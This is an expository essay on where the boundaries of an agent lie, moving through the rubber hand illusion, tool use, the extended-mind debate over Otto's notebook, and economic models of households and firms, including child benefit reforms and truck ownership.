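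Botvinick and Cohen then tested where people felt their hidden hand was. With their eyes closed, participants slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After a long period of matched stroking, they stopped an average of 23 mm closer to the rubber hand than before. In a second group, for whom the strokes were slightly out of step, the judgements moved 13 mm away from it. Psychologists call this shift in the hand's felt position "proprioceptive drift", after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. The first group reported the illusion 42% of the time and the second group 7%.

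*Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Slater and Ehrsson, 2022) describes the usual explanation of the illusion, in which the brain estimates whether what it sees and what it feels have the same cause. Suppose the brain starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the visible hand is its own, and that a seen stroke and a felt stroke coincide 90% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it isn't. Each match then triples the odds, so two matches raise the probability to 50% and four raise it to 90%. A mismatch after the fourth match lowers it to 56%.

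This account fits the finding that a delay of more than about 300 milliseconds usually prevents the illusion, and it predicts that people with a less precise sense of where their arm is will be more susceptible. The participants knew throughout that the hand was rubber, so the change in where they felt their body ended did not depend on their beliefs.

### How much of the effect is suggestion?

Some people readily experience what others suggest to them, such as a magnet pulling their hands together. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) measured this suggestibility in 353 people who also tried the rubber hand illusion. Each extra point on a suggestibility scale from 0 to 5 went with about 0.6 points more agreement, on a seven-point scale, that the illusion had occurred. Suggestibility accounted for about 9% of the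 variation in these ratings and 2% of the variation in drift.

The researchers also tried to change people's expectations by telling one group that matched stroking would work better and another that mismatched stroking would. The instructions had no clear effect on expectations, so the evidence remained correlational.

In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data. They subtracted each person's rating for mismatched stroking from their rating for matched stroking, and found no significant relationship between this difference and suggestibility. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants reported the illusion.

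Lush and Seth (2022), in their *Reply to* Ehrsson's group, answered that the subtraction works only if people expect the same from both kinds of stroking. If everyone expects more from matched stroking, suggestible people may produce the experience and others may simply report what they think the experimenter wants. An earlier study supports the idea that people expect more from matched stroking. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, described the procedure to 140 people, showed them a video and asked where they would feel their hand to be. On average they predicted a drift of 4.5 cm after matched stroking and 1.7 cm after mismatched stroking. They correctly predicted more drift after matched stroking but greatly overestimated the amounts. In the 2020 study, people who weren't told which stroking would work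 better drifted only 0.9 cm after matched stroking and 0.4 cm after mismatched stroking.

Slater and Ehrsson reanalysed the 2020 data and found that matched stroking produced a stronger illusion at every level of suggestibility. The kind of stroking mattered two to three times as much as the other factors, and the expectations people reported beforehand mattered very little. This counts against expectation as the main cause, but it isn't decisive. Ratings may measure expectations poorly, and the effect of any expectation that all the participants shared but did not report would show up in the analysis as an effect of the stroking.

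Mice are useful here because they are unlikely to guess the purpose of an experiment, so expectations are a less likely explanation for their behaviour than for that of psychology students. In *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice*, Hayatou, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the right forelimb of each of ten mice, placed a 3D-printed copy in view and brushed both for two minutes, with either matched or unmatched strokes. Then a sharp object dropped towards the copy. The mice glanced at the copy in both cases, but about a second later they looked towards it again only if the strokes had matched. This difference was smaller when a white block replaced the copy. Looking again is weak evidence that a mouse feels it owns the limb, since matched brushing might make any object more interesting.

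*Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* describes a plan for a more direct test in people, which would suggest to the most suggestible 10% that the usual pattern will reverse. If it did reverse, suggestion would be strong enough to override timing in those people, though it might still have little effect on everyone else.

Even if suggestion is what makes people really feel that a rubber hand is theirs, the felt edge of the body has still moved. It would have stayed where it was only if participants were just saying what the experimenter wanted to hear, and that is hard to reconcile with the results in mice.

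### Does a rake become part of the arm?

A tool adds to the hand instead of replacing it as the rubber hand does. In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and colleagues reported a study of neurons in macaques that had learned to pull in food with a rake. Some neurons in the parietal cortex respond to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. After a monkey had used the rake for a few minutes, some of these neurons also responded to the sight of things near the rake. Just holding the rake did not have this effect. Iriki's group concluded that the rake had become part of the body schema, the brain's working model of the body that guides movement.

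Other researchers suspect that using a tool draws attention to the place where the tool acts. In 2004, Nicholas Holmes, Gemma Calvert and Charles Spence found that when people held tools, lights affected their judgements of touch mainly when the lights were near the handle or the tip. If the brain treated the whole tool as part of the arm, we would expect lights along the shaft to have an effect as well.

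In 2009, Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues found that after people had used a mechanical grabber, they reached with their bare hand as if their arm had grown longer. Attention to the tool's tip doesn't easily explain this, since the tool was gone. Both explanations may still be partly right, because the brain could revise its estimate of the arm's length to guide movement while also attending to the tip. The body that guides reaching and the area a person watches for danger or food could then have different boundaries, and neither has to match the body the person would claim as their own.

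### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that minds can extend into objects too. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the memory does for her.

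Clark and Chalmers didn't want every library book to count as part of someone's mind, so they set conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He always carries it and rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily get at the information in it, and he trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they were less sure that this condition was necessary.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a thing doesn't become part of a system just by being coupled to it. A swimming *E. coli* and the sugar around it affect each other, but the sugar is not part of the cell. Otto and his notebook could likewise affect each other while only Otto thinks. Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people agree on how to read them.

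The objection defeats any argument that the notebook is part of Otto's mind simply because he relies on it. Clark and Chalmers base their case more on the role the notebook plays. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark defends this approach with an imaginary alien whose brain stores some memories as fixed images that it must interpret each time it recalls them. He argues that we would count those images as part of the alien's mind, though they are as inert as ink. He also points to birds that swallow grit, which does nothing by itself but helps them grind and digest their food.

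These examples show that being inert doesn't disqualify the notebook from being part of a mind, but they don't show that it is part of one. Someone who thinks a mind needs meanings of its own will want to know what gives the alien's images such meanings.

### Hohwy's fixed edge and Clark's moving one

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses Markov blankets to draw the line much further in. On his view, as Clark reports it, the mind begins where the receptors deliver their signals and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about movement, mainly in the spinal cord. This puts both Otto's notebook and his hands outside his mind. Such a mind can't tell apart two worlds that would send it the same signals, even if one is a deception.

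Hohwy gives three reasons for leaving the notebook out, and Clark answers each:

1. The brain works by reducing the errors in its predictions, and it is unclear that a notebook takes any part in this. Clark replies that a part of a system needn't do what the whole does. The shape of a hand makes grasping easier without predicting anything.
2. A mind's boundary should enclose whatever keeps prediction errors low over the long run. A gun may help someone deal with a tiger, but only briefly, so the lasting system is most likely the ordinary organism. Clark answers that organisms themselves don't keep one boundary for long. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly with a different body, diet and way of moving, and we count this as one life.
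3. If Otto perceives the notebook, it is outside one boundary, but if it holds his beliefs, it is inside another. There would then be two overlapping agents where we thought there was one. Clark prefers to say that one agent keeps rebuilding its edge. A blind person's cane is part of how they sense the street while they are using it, and an object to look for once they have dropped it.

Clark concludes that people have many blankets, one inside another, and that which one we emphasise depends on our purposes. He concedes that blankets therefore can't settle some of the questions he cares about. In one experiment he describes, people read emotional sentences more slowly after Botox injections stiffened their faces. The face might be part of the process of understanding or might only supply it with signals, and asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket just restates that question.

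Hohwy's appeal to blankets has the same weakness, since the blanket depends on what we first count as internal, and he starts with the brain alone. His case therefore rests on his reasons for starting there. The second reason is the strongest, because most tools come and go while the organism stays, but this reason is weakest for someone like Otto, who always carries his notebook.

### Could evidence decide between them?

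Suppose the museum could be at either of two addresses, and an observer wants to predict which way Otto will walk tomorrow. If the observer knows only the state of Otto's brain and senses tonight, both directions are equally likely, and the observer has to read his notebook to get the missing bit of information. For Inga, knowing the state of her brain would be enough to make the prediction.

If the observer instead follows Otto from one instant to the next, the notebook adds nothing to predictions about him either, because its contents reach his brain only through his eyes. Hohwy's boundary therefore works well for predicting what Otto does in the next tenth of a second, and Clark's works well for predicting what he does over the next day. Critch's measure of leakage also depends on the length of the time step.

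This test can't show that the notebook belongs to Otto's mind, because a street sign he always followed would pass it too. A better test would be to secretly change the entry. If Otto walked to the wrong street and was as puzzled as Inga would be by a false memory, the entry would be working like a belief. If he compared the entry with a map first, he would be treating it as something he had been told.

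Another test is what happens when Otto learns something new. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will probably stop planning to eat at the café next door to it. Otto's note about the café won't change until he reads it and makes the connection. The more such differences there are, the less the notebook resembles memory. But Clark can say that a brain might also hold memories that don't update on their own, and Hohwy can say that even a notebook that worked exactly like memory would be separate from the mind. Experiments can show how alike the notebook and a memory are, but not how alike they must be for both to count as parts of a mind.

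### Modelling a person with their tools

Someone who only wants to predict Otto's behaviour can choose either boundary, but the choice changes how the model describes the same events.

| What happens | Notebook inside the agent | Notebook outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Otto writes down an address | He forms a memory | He acts on his surroundings |
| He looks it up | He remembers | He perceives |
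| A stranger alters the entry | The stranger tampers with his memory | The stranger gives him false evidence |
| He leaves the notebook on a bus | He loses his memory | He loses a source of information |

Including the notebook in a model of Otto makes the model simpler and the preferences it attributes to him steadier. If he has written "visit my sister on Sundays", a model that includes the notebook can represent one preference that lasts for years, while a model of his brain alone may contain no lasting wish to see her, only a weekly reaction to the page.

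A model that counts the notebook as part of Otto can't represent his decision to open it, or the time that takes. If he leaves it at home one day in twenty, his mistakes will look like random forgetfulness. A model that treats the notebook as separate from him can predict which days they will fall on. It can also be used to examine whether he would do better with larger handwriting.

The reinforcement learning convention puts whatever the agent can't change at will in the environment. Otto can rewrite an address in his notebook whenever he likes, but Inga can't choose to remember a different one. Oddly, the convention therefore gives more reason to count his notebook as part of the agent than to count her memory.

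Devices that act for their users can also move the boundary inwards. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) argue in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* that a tool can extend what a person senses and does, but that people who hand a task to an intelligent tool give up some of their actions and stop attending to some of their senses. A driver who lets the car steer no longer controls the wheel and may stop watching the lane markings. If our model of the driver still included the steering, we would wrongly predict that the car would swerve when she dozed off.

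Murray-Smith and colleagues suggest finding such shifts by detecting Markov blankets in records of people using their devices, but they haven't tried it. They would still have to choose which variables to record and at what time step. Intervening, for example by briefly distracting the driver, would also help, because a car that holds its lane on a straight road looks much the same in the data whoever is steering.

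## When can a household or a firm be modelled as one agent?

Economists often model a family or a company as a single agent, even though each member has their own preferences. A family with a front door and a joint bank account has a boundary that is easy to find, but its members may have no consistent preferences as a group, even if each of them has consistent preferences alone.

### Three people and three holidays

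Suppose a family of three votes on where to go on holiday.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beach | Mountains | City |
| Ben | Mountains | City | Beach |
| Cleo | City | Beach | Mountains |

By two votes to one each time, the family prefers the beach to the mountains (Ana and Cleo), the mountains to the city (Ana and Ben), and the city to the beach (Ben and Cleo). The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. No utility function can represent one, because the beach would need a higher number than the mountains, the mountains than the city, and the city than the beach.

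If the family votes on two places first and then puts the winner against the third, the place left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the holiday. A travel agent could also charge the family a small fee for each change of booking as it moved from the mountains to the beach, then to the city, then back to the mountains, with a majority in favour of every change.

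Cycles aren't necessarily common. If each person is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, three people voting on three options produce a cycle one time in 18. Some choices can't produce a cycle. If the family is deciding how many nights to stay, and each person prefers lengths closer to their own favourite, the middle person's favourite beats every alternative.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem in general. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can do all of the following: produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and avoid simply copying one member. The family could instead add up how much each person wants each holiday, but then someone has to decide how to compare the strength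 of Ana's wants with Ben's, and their choices alone don't reveal that.

### One utility function for a whole family

The "unitary" model of the household treats the family as one agent with one utility function and one budget, and predicts that it will buy whatever gives the highest utility within that budget. Paul Samuelson defended the model in 1956 by supposing that family members agree on how much weight each person's wishes should get. Gary Becker later supposed instead that one member cares about the others and has enough money to decide how much everyone ends up with.

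Suppose a father in Becker's model has £300 a week and a mother has £100. He gives her £50 because he likes the resulting split of £250 and £150 best. If the government takes £30 from him and gives it to her, he cuts his gift to £20, and they end up with the same amounts as before. He can offset a transfer this way only up to £50, the amount he was giving her. If the government moves £80, he would like £30 of it back but can't take it, so they end up with £220 and £180.

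Apart from such cases, the unitary model predicts "income pooling", meaning that a family's spending depends on its total income and not on who receives it. This is hard to test by comparing families. If families with higher-earning wives spend more on women's clothes, the wives may have more say, or they may need more clothes for work. A better test would move money from one partner to the other for reasons unrelated to the family's tastes.

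### When Britain paid mothers instead of fathers

A British reform in the late 1970s came close to doing this. Before 1977, parents received support for their children through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979, the government had phased this out and replaced it with child benefit, a tax-free payment to the mother. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, estimates that the amount moved between partners was about 6% of an average household's spending.

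Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used household spending surveys to compare what families bought before and after the change. They looked at clothing because it is usually clear whether a man, a woman or a child will use it, unlike most food or heating. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's, which is hard to explain if only the family's total income matters.

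Later work both supports the finding and casts doubt on it. Fisher reports that Jennifer Ward-Batts found that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's fell by 43%. Families also spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and takeaway meals, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. But Hotchkiss (2005), in a follow-up also called *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that relative spending on women's clothing had also risen among childless couples. The reform didn't affect them, so some wider change, perhaps in fashion or prices, may have been responsible. She concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out either income pooling or bargaining.

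Ward-Batts, who studied a wider range of goods, did not find similar shifts among childless couples. This makes a general trend less likely to explain the whole pattern, but all families with children received the new benefit, so nobody can compare them with similar families that did not. The name of the payment could also have mattered, because parents might have felt that they should spend a "child benefit" on their children, whichever parent received it. This could explain the toys, but it is harder to see how it would explain the women's clothes.

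Fisher studied a second reform, from 2003. Tax credits for low-paid parents had usually arrived with the father's wages, but the government now paid a large part of them to the children's main carer, who was the woman in 87% of couples. He compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, who were less affected, between 2001 and 2005. This time he found no clear effect on clothing spending. Low-income couples spent about 34% less on gambling than they would have if their spending had followed the middle-income trend, and they spent more on toys and musical instruments.

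The largest change was in home improvements. Fisher gives the increase as 108.6%, but his formula and estimate imply 1,086%, which is nearly twelve times the earlier level. Low-income couples had previously spent only £1.31 a week on average, so a few large projects could raise the average a lot. Spending on holidays fell, but the fall was clear only when he left out the best-paid fifth of the low-income group.

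Fisher suggests that a man who thinks the relationship might end would rather pay for a holiday now than for a kitchen he may not be there to use. If so, the partners had different preferences, and paying the mother gave hers more influence. But Fisher tested 14 kinds of spending, and one or two would probably meet his loosest threshold for statistical significance by chance.

### Two agents behind one front door

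If it matters who receives the money, economists need a model with more than one decision-maker. Bargaining models treat each partner as an agent and predict what they will agree on from what each would have if they failed to agree (their disagreement point). The prediction depends on what happens if a couple can't agree.

In one family of bargaining models, a couple who cannot agree will divorce. Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak argue in *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market* that for many couples a more realistic outcome is an unhappy marriage in which they stop cooperating and each does only what convention expects of a husband or wife. Suppose a couple who cooperate can produce 100 units to divide, and they share the gain from cooperating equally. Child benefit is worth 10 units, and after a divorce the mother would receive it in any case.

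| What happens if they can't agree | Who receives the benefit now | Fallback (father, mother) | Agreed division (father, mother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative marriage | Father | 40, 20 | 60, 40 |
| Uncooperative marriage | Mother | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| Divorce | Father | 30, 20 | 55, 45 |
| Divorce | Mother | 30, 20 | 55, 45 |

Paying the mother makes a difference only when the alternative to agreement is an uncooperative marriage. Finding that the payment had no effect would therefore not show that the couple were a single agent, since two partners bargaining under the threat of divorce would also ignore it.

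Separate agents can look like one in other ways too. *Distributional Effects in Household Models* examines couples who don't cooperate, where each partner chooses how much to spend on things they both value. If both pay towards the children's food and the government moves £10 from him to her, he can pay £10 less and she £10 more, so nothing changes. The effect of such a reform may also fade as new couples form. Lundberg and Pollak show that if couples could make binding agreements before marriage about how much one would give the other, those who married after the reform would cancel it out completely.

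"Collective" models leave open how the couple bargain. As Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017) explain in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, they assume only that the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Under standard assumptions, the couple then act as if they were maximising

μ × (her utility) + (1 − μ) × (his utility)

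where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents her influence. If the couple have £100 to divide and each one's utility is the logarithm of what they spend on themselves, she gets £40 when μ is 0.4 and £50 when it is 0.5.

If μ never changed, this weighted sum would be an ordinary utility function and the couple would be one agent. If μ depends on who receives child benefit, the couple still behave like one agent at any given moment, but that agent's preferences change when the government changes who receives the payment. So whether we can treat a household as one agent depends partly on the question we are asking. A unitary model may predict a family's electricity use next winter well enough, but predict poorly what will happen if the government pays a benefit to the other parent.

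The collective model can also be tested. Suppose that moving the benefit to mothers raises spending on toys by £2 and lowers spending on tobacco by £1. If a change in divorce law affects spending only by giving mothers more influence, it should also raise spending on toys by twice as much as it lowers spending on tobacco, because both changes work through μ. A very different ratio would be evidence against the model.

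Lechene, Browning and Chiappori argue in *Collective and unitary models* that income pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a household to count as unitary. They would call a household unitary if its purchases respond to prices as a single agent's would. For example, after adjusting for the effect on the household's purchasing power, adding a penny to the price of tea should change how much coffee it buys by as much as adding a penny to the price of coffee changes how much tea it buys. A couple who pool their income could still fail this test if μ depends on prices but not on who is paid.

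Modelling a household as one agent with a single utility function also hides how its members share what they have, so such a model can't be used to estimate each member's share. *Gender inequality in expenditure* (2025) uses spending on men's and women's clothing to estimate what share of adult spending went to women in British households between 1978 and 2019. The estimate depends on a model that links clothing to everything else people consume.

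### Where does a firm end?

A firm's boundary is harder to find than a household's. A bakery can employ its own delivery drivers or pay another company to deliver its bread, and in either case the same vans might follow the same routes.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need in a market. He answered that using a market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier, agreeing a price and writing a contract. Inside a firm, a manager can avoid some of these costs by telling employees what to do, but managing gets harder as the firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm will expand until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out in the market.

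Suppose that dealing with an outside supplier takes the bakery 6 units of time and effort for each activity. Managing one activity in-house takes 2 units, a second adds 4, a third adds 6 and a fourth adds 8. The bakery will manage two activities itself, be indifferent about the third, and buy in the fourth. If software reduced the time and effort of dealing with a supplier to 3 units, the bakery would manage only one activity itself.

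On this account, the firm's boundary is emergent because it follows from the costs of organising work. But the account explains nothing unless we can measure those costs independently of where the boundary falls. If we infer that managing drivers must be cheap because the bakery employs them, the theory will fit any firm. Coase also left it unclear what changes when an activity moves inside the firm, since an employee can refuse an instruction much as a supplier can refuse an order.

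In two papers, from 1986 and 1990, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed that a firm is a collection of assets under common ownership. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so someone must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. They define the owner of an asset as the person with that right.

Suppose a baker can spend 6 units learning to use an unusual oven well, and that learning would create 10 units of extra value. No court could check how well the baker had learned, so a contract can't specify the payment in advance.

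- If someone else owns the oven, the baker's new skill is useless without the owner's permission. By the time they bargain over the gain, the baker has already spent the 6 units and can't recover them. If they split the 10 equally, the baker gets 5, which is less than the cost. The baker expects this and doesn't learn.
- If the baker owns the oven, nobody can demand a share. The baker gets all 10, makes a profit of 4 and does the learning.

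Giving the oven to the baker weakens someone else's position. Suppose a merchant could spend 6 units finding customers for the oven's bread, which would create 20. The merchant will do this whoever owns the oven, since half of 20 is more than 6. The baker should therefore own it, and both will invest. If finding customers created only 10, the merchant would invest only as the oven's owner, so only one of the two investments would happen. Joint ownership wouldn't help if it gave each of them a veto, because each would again get only half.

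### Who owns the truck?

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested a related theory on American trucks. Some drivers own their trucks, while others drive company trucks. An owner has a reason to look after the truck. A company driver may prefer to drive fast, which wears out the engine, and take longer breaks, and the company used to have no way to check.

Return journeys are harder to plan, though, when drivers own their trucks. Dispatchers usually arrange a load for the way back while the truck is on the road. By convention, the owner has the final say over how a truck is used, so a driver who owns one can refuse the load and drive away, or hold out for better terms.

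This suggests that drivers should be more likely to own trucks that make long journeys, which leave more scope for careless driving, and trucks that rarely carry a return load. Census surveys from 1987 fit both predictions. Drivers owned 14.6% of all tractor-trailers but over a fifth of those used mainly for long journeys. They owned about 18% of those that pulled trailers that usually come back empty, such as logging or livestock trailers, and 14% of the rest.

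Then companies began to install on-board computers. The simplest kind cost about $500 and recorded a truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use, so companies could see how their drivers had driven. Drivers who owned their trucks could still refuse loads. If the theory is right, companies should have replaced some of these drivers with employees.

By 1992, companies had installed the computers in about a fifth of trucks, and the share that drivers owned had fallen to 10.1%. Baker and Hubbard sorted trucks into narrow groups by state, cargo, trailer and distance, such as California trucks that carried food long distances in refrigerated trailers. Driver ownership fell most in the groups where companies installed the most computers. From this they estimated that the computers were linked to just over a quarter of the overall fall.

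Companies did not install the computers at random. If return loads became easier to find on some routes, for example, companies there might have wanted both more computers and more trucks of their own. To reduce this problem, Baker and Hubbard used only the differences in adoption that they could predict from the type of cargo. Companies that carry petroleum have extra reasons to install computers, such as satisfying insurers, but bargaining over the return load happens after the petroleum has been delivered. With this method, Baker and Hubbard attributed about half the fall to the computers. They had to assume that nothing else about the cargo was changing who owned the trucks.

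Fuel records also fit the theory. Trucks with computers used less fuel than those without, and the difference was larger for company drivers, who had more reason to change how they drove once someone could check. The results for short journeys don't fit, because groups that adopted more computers moved towards driver ownership. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to combining different kinds of journey in one group, since the pattern didn't appear when they compared individual trucks.

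Their companion paper, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, examines whether businesses that ship goods use their own trucks or hire a trucking company. Device features that monitored drivers made businesses more likely to use their own trucks, while those that helped dispatchers coordinate journeys made them more likely to hire. The same device could therefore move a firm's boundary outwards or inwards, depending on which problem it solved. In both cases the trucks and roads stayed the same, and the boundary moved because people could observe drivers or coordinate journeys in new ways.

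### Does a firm want anything?

Ownership can determine which trucks belong to a firm without giving the firm any preferences. Economists usually assume that a firm wants profit. This is reasonable if its owners care only about money, because they will then rank most plans the same way. But if one owner wants growth, another wants safety and a third wants a quick payout, their votes can form a cycle like the family's.

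The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups nevertheless have beliefs and preferences of their own. They start from a problem with group beliefs that resembles Condorcet's problem with group preferences. Suppose three directors of a trucking company agree to install computers only if drivers are damaging the trucks and the computers would prevent the damage.

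| | Are drivers damaging the trucks? | Would computers stop them? | Install computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can treat all members equally, treat all questions alike and still guarantee consistent answers whatever the members believe. To act on consistent views, a board must sometimes depart from what most of its members think about a question. It could, for example, vote only on the first two questions and accept the conclusion that follows. The company would then install the computers, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

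List and Pettit think a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised, but they conclude that we can't work out the group's view on a question from its members' views on that question alone. If a company keeps its decisions consistent over time and acts on them, they think we should count it as an agent in its own right.

An individualist can reply that only people act. Max Weber took this view in sociology, treating a state or a company as the outcome of what particular people do. Anyone who knew the three directors' views and which questions they would vote on could predict the decision without mentioning the company's beliefs. The directors can also manipulate the procedure. The second director could prevent the installation by pretending to think that drivers weren't damaging the trucks. The company would then officially believe that they weren't, although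 two of the three directors privately thought they were.

A group's members and its decision procedure determine what it does, but it can still be useful to describe the group as one agent, just as it is useful to describe a glider in the Game of Life as one object even though the game's rules determine its behaviour. A rival may be able to predict that a company will match a price cut without knowing who its directors are, and the prediction may still hold after all of them have retired. If so, treating the company as an agent captures a pattern that a list of the directors' opinions would miss. But moving as one is not enough to show that a group has goals. A flock of starlings can turn together, and keep doing so as birds join and leave, because each bird adjusts to its neighbours.

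A company would show better evidence of being one agent if it changed its plans when their consequences changed, and did so in the same way whichever part of it was affected. One could adapt the income-pooling test for households. Suppose a company earns the same total profit in each of two years, but most of it comes from trucking in the first year and from warehouses in the second. If its opportunities haven't changed but it spends more on whichever division earned more, its managers are probably bargaining with one another, and a model with several agents will predict its investments better.

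Even a company that passed this test might have different boundaries as an agent and as an owner of assets. A driver who owns a truck and accepts every load carries out the company's plans just as an employee would, so we could count that driver as part of the company when predicting where the goods will go tomorrow. The difference in ownership matters when the dispatcher offers a load that the driver doesn't want.
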